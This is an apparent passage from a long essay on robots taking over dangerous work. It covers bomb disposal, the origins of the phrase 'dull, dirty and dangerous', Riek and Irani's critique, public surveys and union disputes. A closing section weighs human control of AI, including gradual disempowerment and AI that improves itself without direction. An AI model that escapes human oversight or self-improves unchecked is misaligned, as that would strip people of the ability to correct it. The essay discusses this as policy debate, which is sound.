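Bomb disposal robots would be a first step towards gradual disempowerment only if using them made people more likely to hand other work over to machines later. There is little sign that this has happened. More than 50 years after the first Wheelbarrow robot, technicians still choose the aim point and fire the disruptor. Coding agents came out of research on language, and programmers who turn on automatic approval do so to save time. They would very probably do the same if police forces had never used robots.

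The robot also did not make organisations stop needing people, which is what the thesis depends on. The British Army needed its technicians' judgement as much after 1972 as before. Driverless mines are a closer match because they need far fewer people, but their former drivers could look for jobs in an economy that still needed workers. One industry can lose nearly all its workers without the public losing any influence over the state.

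Ukraine's robots fit the thesis more closely. Many Ukrainian soldiers are absent without leave, and a government at war has to take account of people who refuse to fight. Biletskyi's plan to replace a third of his front-line troops with machines would reduce the number of soldiers whose cooperation he needs. That is reasonable for a country resisting invasion, and the robots still need crews. The same independence from soldiers would be far more dangerous if a ruler had it when his troops were refusing to fire on a crowd. The need for soldiers who will obey is one of the oldest limits on governments, and machines bought to save lives could weaken it, but only if they no longer needed human operators.

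Across all these cases, the thesis of gradual disempowerment depends on what happens after machines replace workers. Checks could lapse and wages could fall as a share of income while people still had the power to tax the profits, make companies liable for errors or slow the handover. Disempowerment requires those powers to fail just when people have the most reason to use them. None of the cases, from bomb disposal to warehouses, shows that happening, but they could hardly do so, because each took place in a society where most adults still had work that somebody needed.

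Delegating for convenience may also affect how people delegate dangerous work. Technicians who have spent years letting agents act without approval in their offices may come to see the "approve" button on a disruptor as a formality and do without it. If a shot went wrong, they would be behind the cordon, and the owner of the building beside the bomb would bear most of the loss.

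## How the public debate has framed the choice

People who argue about robots at work are more likely to use a stock phrase, and seldom mention levels of automation or deaths per 100,000 workers. The best-known phrase is that machines should do work that is "dull, dirty and dangerous". Roboticists have used it for more than 40 years to explain why their machines are worth building. Almost everyone would accept it for bomb disposal, but people have also applied it to many other kinds of work.

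### Where the phrase came from

Military planners argued for sending machines into danger long before they had the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous". In 1944 General Henry Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces, wanted to put as much pressure as possible on the enemy and remarked that using machines to do it meant "saving lives at the outset", according to Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs*. Nuclear weapons then added contamination as a reason to use machines. *Unmanned Aviation*, a history of drones, traces the "dirty" part of the phrase to the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, when radio-controlled bombers flew some of the missions to gather data after the explosions.

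In 1948 the U.S. Air Force decided that the risk to crews was "manageable" and replaced the drones with crewed jets, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005). The pilots wore 60-pound (27-kilogram) lead suits. Some of them died, either because the suit trapped them after a crash or from the long-term effects of radiation. Drones had already been doing the job for two years, so a lack of technology doesn't explain the decision.

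In the late 1990s Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Robotic Air Force* described the new drones as built for jobs "too boring, hazardous, or expensive" for aircrews. By 2001 the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) could cite "dull", "dirty" and "dangerous" as a common description of such jobs. The 2005 edition gave an example of each. The "dull" job was flying bombers on 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia in 1999, when commanders thought 40 hours would be the limit for their crews. The "dirty" job was sampling fallout, and the "dangerous" one was reconnaissance.

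Each word in these documents refers to a limit on what a crew can do or survive, not to whether pilots dislike the work. "Dull" means that people can't stay alert for days, and "dirty" means fallout or poison gas.

Japan had a similar phrase for jobs that people did dislike. According to Kuwahara's *Migrant Workers in the Post-War History of Japan*, young Japanese avoided factories and building sites during a labour shortage in the 1980s, and the press called such jobs "3K", for *kitsui* (demanding), *kitanai* (dirty) and *kiken* (dangerous). Many of these jobs were badly paid, but young people also avoided some well-paid ones because they looked less smart than office work. Employers filled the gap with migrants from countries such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Iran, many of whom entered as tourists and stayed on illegally.

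Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, say that the robotics phrase came from the Japanese one. This is doubtful because Nakajima and colleagues found the English phrase in robotics papers from 1981, a few years before the shortage that Kuwahara describes. The wording also differs, since the Japanese phrase has "demanding" where the English one has "dull". The confusion may come from another English phrase, "dangerous, demeaning and dirty", a label for the jobs that migrants often do, which *Assimilating into the Japanese Labour Market* derives from the 3Ks. Japan could well be the source of that label while the American military shaped the one that roboticists use.

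The Japanese example also suggests that calling a job dirty can make it harder to fill. *Assimilating into the Japanese Labour Market* reports that the 3K stereotype discouraged young people from going into construction, where the workforce fell from 4.08 million in 1992 to 3.35 million in 2012. The label can't explain the whole 18% fall, because Japan's economic boom had ended at the start of that period. But the way people talk about a job may contribute to a shortage that they then cite as a reason for building robots.

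### What roboticists mean by it

Nakajima and colleagues, most of whom work at a robotics research institute, collected 919 papers published between 1980 and 2024 that use the phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous". Only 25 of them (2.7%) define any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) name a specific job. Those 80 mention 96 jobs, most often pilot, soldier and farmer. Other papers name broad categories such as "home care" without explaining what supposedly makes the work dull or dangerous. About a fifth cite a source for the idea, but few of the sources define it either.

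The researchers warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which roboticists agree on the phrase without checking that they mean the same jobs. A paper about a better gripper can be sound even if its introduction uses the phrase without defining it. The missing definition matters more when a research team chooses which job to automate, because the team may be relying on its own impression of work that none of its members has done.

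The definitions that Nakajima and colleagues did find vary widely. The table paraphrases four of them.

| Year of paper | Dull | Dirty | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Flights too long for a pilot to endure | A threat of biological or chemical contamination | Most combat missions |
| 2008 | Monitoring a bridge crossing | Searching contaminated areas | Disarming a homemade bomb |
| 2011 | Giving directions in a shopping centre for hours | Picking a key out of the rubbish | No definition listed |
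| 2023 | Repetitive or tedious | Unpleasant | A risk to security |

Some recent papers still use the military meanings, in which a dirty job was dangerous because it involved contamination that could kill someone. Others have widened "dirty" to include smelly rubbish. Someone can therefore agree that a robot should search a building full of nerve gas without agreeing that robots should empty bins.

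In 2005 the Pentagon used the phrase "dull, dirty or dangerous". The "or" means that any one of the three is reason enough to send a machine, so tedium counts as much as danger. A great many jobs meet that test, whereas few are all three.

### From bomb disposal to delivering pizza

Digital Trends' *Dear robots*, a popular article listing jobs that machines ought to take, moves easily from danger to other reasons for automation. It argues that there is "no logical reason" to risk people in bomb disposal and logging if robots can do the work adequately. It then recommends automating warehouse work because it is monotonous, some legal work because lawyers are expensive, and deliveries because the hours are bad and parcels go missing. Each may be a fair reason, but only drivers, loggers and bomb technicians are on the list mainly because their work kills people. Automating bomb disposal protects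 the technicians themselves, whereas cheaper legal work benefits clients.

The article adds that taking bad jobs away from people is right only if those same people get safer, better-paid and more interesting ones. As reassurance, it cites a forecast that robots would destroy 75 million jobs while 133 million new ones would appear. The forecast doesn't meet that condition, because the people who get the new jobs may not be those who lost the old ones.

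Refuse collection seems to be dull, dirty and dangerous. Nakajima and colleagues report that American collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate, and that the public gives the job a prestige score of 34 out of 100. In a government survey, 57% of collectors said they make repetitive motions continually, and only 39% felt free to set their own tasks and priorities. But collectors in other studies said they enjoyed the company of their crew, the people on their routes and the variety of the work. New York's sanitation workers have their own slang, informal rules and mutual aid groups.

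The US government's workplace safety institute recommends trucks with a mechanical arm that picks up the bins. The arm protects workers' backs and keeps them out of traffic, but it also leaves one driver alone in a cab with a joystick, watched by cameras. At the American value of a statistical life, eliminating a collector's risk of fatal injury would be worth about $4,900 a year, and the arm removes only part of that risk. Fewer nonfatal injuries would add to the benefit. Some collectors would give up working with a crew to protect their backs and others wouldn't, and calling the job dangerous doesn't show how many would.

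Outsiders can misjudge dull work. Nakajima and colleagues cite a study of women in India who walk for miles to gather firewood, which looks like drudgery but gives some of them time to talk and help each other. The smoke from their stoves harms their health. A cleaner stove would remove that danger, while a machine that delivered the wood would end the walk without reducing the smoke.

### Riek and Irani's critique

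Riek is a roboticist, and Irani studies technology and labour. They set out to refute five arguments they often hear from technologists: that nobody wants the jobs, that a shortage of workers makes robots necessary, that robots will help workers rather than replace them, that better jobs will follow, and that everyone will have more leisure.

They concede at the start that there is "little dispute" that robots suit highly toxic and dangerous jobs, such as cleaning up hazardous waste or clearing mines. They object to treating dull and dirty jobs the same way, because poor conditions often make them dull or dirty. Caring for an elderly person can be unpleasant and risky, but it can also be safe and satisfying if the carer has proper equipment, enough time, decent pay and respect. A repetitive task is more bearable if workers control its pace or alternate it with others. On this view, using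 a robot may eliminate a job that a better employer could have improved.

Riek and Irani make a similar point about staff shortages. American public services lose workers to heavy workloads and compulsory overtime, and schools struggle to recruit teachers where pay is low and living costs are high. Machines don't address any of these causes. Employers who say they only want to help staff may also end up automating part of their work. Staff at the bank JP Morgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise worked closely with AI tools meant to assist them, and after a year they had unknowingly trained the tools to do key parts of their own jobs.

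Hug, a robot that a Japanese nursing home acquired to lift patients, is a telling example for the argument that machines should do dangerous work to keep people safe. Lifting injures carers' backs, so Hug addressed a real danger. Within days the staff had put it in a closet. Residents found it uncomfortable, and carers felt that it took away what they valued most, caring for people with their own hands. This was one home and one clumsy machine, and a better lift might have been welcome. But the carers decided that the protection Hug offered wasn't worth what they lost.

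The paper is openly one-sided. Riek and Irani describe their method as "inoculation", a technique from union organising in which people hear a common argument along with the rebuttals to it. They give less attention to cases in which workers were glad to hand a task over. Their argument about conditions is also weak in one respect. Employers could improve many bad jobs, but some have stayed bad for decades, and a carer with an injured back gains nothing from a reform that never comes. Poor conditions also make some work dangerous as well as dull, so their reasoning applies in part to the dangerous jobs they concede to machines. Better training or more time might protect a deminer, for example, though the mine would still be dangerous.

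The best reply from within robotics accepts much of this. The RAI Institute, where Nakajima works, wants engineers to make jobs safer "without making them terrible in a different way". It suggests gathering evidence on how dangerous, stigmatized and routine a job is, and asking the workers what they think, before choosing what to automate. It also points to overlooked dangers that robots could reduce. Most protective equipment, for example, comes in men's sizes, which leaves women at greater risk. Looking only at jobs with a dangerous reputation would miss those workers.

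Consulting workers is a good answer to the charge that roboticists don't know which jobs are bad. It is a weaker answer to Riek and Irani's concern about power, since a company can consult its workers carefully and then ignore them. Engineers also choose tasks by how easy they are for robots, as well as by need. Delivering a takeaway, for example, is much less dangerous than felling a tree but much easier for a robot. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* finds that robots that navigate by themselves already deliver food in several cities and move goods in warehouses, while most industrial and household tasks have not reached commercial use.

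### What people say they want

In *Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull* (2008), Takayama, Ju and Nass studied which jobs the public would give to robots. They recruited 250 people online and showed each of them 28 occupations, drawn at random from 812 in an American government database. For each occupation, they asked whether robots or people were more capable of doing the job, and which the respondent would be more comfortable with if both were equally capable. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from robots to people.

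Respondents favoured robots for jobs that need memory, sharp perception and a service orientation, and people for jobs that need artistry, evaluation, judgement or diplomacy. They also favoured robots more when the middle of the scale was labelled "both robots and people" than when it was labelled "either robots or people". Takayama and colleagues took this to mean that people would rather work with robots than be replaced by them.

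The data were thin, however. The 250 people rated 28 occupations each, which gives about nine ratings per occupation. The researchers then searched 277 job characteristics for the ones that best matched the ratings, and a search that wide will turn up some matches by chance.

A follow-up, Ju and Takayama's *Should Robots or People Do These Jobs?*, gave reason for caution. It compared 134 robotics experts with 258 other people, using the same questions. The experts were more willing to give jobs to robots, but only by a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The wording had the opposite effect this time, as respondents were more favorable to robots that worked in place of people. The non-experts also thought people would be better than robots at jobs needing memory and customer service, the opposite of the 2008 finding. Among the experts, one predictor of a preference for people was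 work in cramped spaces, where the British Army wants to send its T4 robots.

Larger surveys have the same problem with wording. In the European Commission's 2017 Eurobarometer, 84% of respondents across the EU agreed that robots are necessary because they can do jobs that are too hard or too dangerous for people. In the same survey, 72% agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, so most respondents must have agreed with both statements. Because the first question combines hard jobs with dangerous ones, the 84% doesn't measure support for using robots in dangerous work alone, such as bomb disposal. In the 2012 round, 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people, which is among the jobs that technologists most often describe as short of workers.

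Workers' answers about their own tasks are more useful because they know the work. In 2025, Stanford researchers led by Yijia Shao asked 1,500 American workers about tasks that AI agents might do for them, mostly at a computer. Workers favoured automation for about 46% of the tasks, even after the researchers asked them to consider losing their jobs or enjoying the work less. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. Physical danger hardly arises in such jobs, so the result shows demand for delegation for the sake of convenience. It also shows that workers would rather keep more than half of these tasks.

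None of these surveys asked people to choose between their current job and a safer one, with the pay and the number of posts stated. Someone who agrees that robots should do dangerous work may be imagining a bomb technician working from behind a cordon, or a lorry driver who has lost their job.

### Rescue

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in a 1920 play, taking it from *robota*, or compulsory labour. Scientific American's *Meet Your Plastic Pal* (2026) recounts how the lead character dreams of ending poverty by having mechanical slaves do everyone's work, and how the robots later rise up against their makers. Some people still argue that robots can rescue us from bad work, and others that we could lose control of them. A third group, mostly workers and their unions, argues about livelihoods.

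Generals and robot makers usually speak of rescuing people from danger. Arnold did so in 1944, and Dominic Asquith of Minerva does so when he presents a humanoid robot as a way to spare bomb technicians the long walk. Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in 2021 as a machine for dangerous, repetitive and boring tasks, which is the old phrase "dull, dirty and dangerous" with "repetitive" in place of "dirty". Within a few minutes he also predicted that physical work would become a choice, extending the argument from work that might kill someone to all physical work.

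Arguments that machines save lives tend to leave out what else their owners gain. The 2005 Pentagon roadmap is an exception, listing "lower political and human cost" among the advantages of drones. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot in May 1960, the United States stopped flying crewed aircraft over the country. Between 1965 and 1971 it lost seven reconnaissance drones over China, and hardly anyone noticed. Using drones kept pilots from being killed or imprisoned, and it also spared the government the kind of embarrassment that had ended the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

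According to the Hoover Institution, American officials who promoted uncrewed weapons believed that the public would turn against wars with many casualties, so they wanted technology that would protect troops and keep public support. Protecting troops is a good reason to build a weapon, but voters who hear only about the soldiers it will save don't learn whether it will be used more often.

### Livelihood

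In October 2024 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days over pay and automation. Some of their signs read "Machines don't feed families". Their union's president, Harold Daggett, treated automated cranes and gates as a threat to a way of life. Donald Trump, then president-elect, took the union's side that December, arguing that the money saved was nowhere near worth the harm to workers. Employers and the union reached a deal in January 2025 that protected existing jobs and set terms for new technology.

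The slogan, which is about wages, is as true as Ukrainian soldiers' remark that robots don't bleed, and a port crane driver may care about both wages and wounds. Unions can win terms on how employers introduce machines, as the dockworkers did, but individual workers rarely can. Mining companies offered their drivers retraining, but that may be unusual. Riek and Irani cite a McKinsey survey of more than 300 executives, most of whom thought retraining was very important, though very few had invested in it.

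Unions also appeal to safety. The Teamsters, who represent American truck drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless lorries, and argued that this would protect other road users as well as jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A person in the cab could take over after a fault, but would first have to monitor the machine for hours, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. The bills would also have kept that person exposed to the crashes that make driving a lorry dangerous.

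Nurses have a better claim to be defending both patients and jobs, because much of nursing consists of noticing what a machine might miss. Cathy Kennedy, president of the California Nurses Association, has said that "no nurse should be replaced by a robot". When a researcher who co-wrote *The Future Is Rosie?* took a prototype to a hospital, the first nurse to speak to the team assumed it was meant to take nurses' jobs. Others found it cute and posed for pictures with it, including one wearing a badge that read "Trust Nurses, Not AI".

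People who defend livelihoods say least about the workers injured in the existing jobs. Disputes over how many lorry drivers a company will employ leave out the drivers who die on the road. Defenders of livelihoods can also treat keeping a job and keeping an income as the same thing. If a haulier used its savings to provide pensions or retraining for the drivers it no longer needed, some might prefer that to more years of driving. Unions have good reason to doubt such offers, because members can enforce a job guarantee more easily than a promise of help after they leave.

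### Control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

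Burnham and OpenAI worry about a loss of human control that would not show up in a union contract or an injury rate. But the humans in control could be workers, engineers or managers. Riek and Irani describe a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, where machinists receive a specification and decide for themselves how to make the part with computer-controlled tools. At the American manufacturers Caterpillar and John Deere, engineers specified the process in detail and machinists carried it out. Both arrangements put humans in control, but the first gives machinists more say over their work. A picker in an Amazon warehouse also works under human control, in the sense that a manager can change the target.

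A limit on ability would also do little to restrict delegation to systems below the limit. A company that stops checking a coding agent's work because the checks cost more than they save has given up some control, even if the agent's abilities are modest. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way without any system exceeding a limit set by governments. Rules about oversight address this problem more directly, provided they specify which decision a person must make and how much time the person has to make it.

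People who argue for control can forget that keeping a person involved can do harm when that person is the one in danger, or is too slow. The wounded Ukrainian whose evacuation robot stopped more than 300 times needed a machine that could keep driving without its operator. An agreement that required human approval for every movement would have left him on the road, but one that required it only for firing a weapon would not have affected him.
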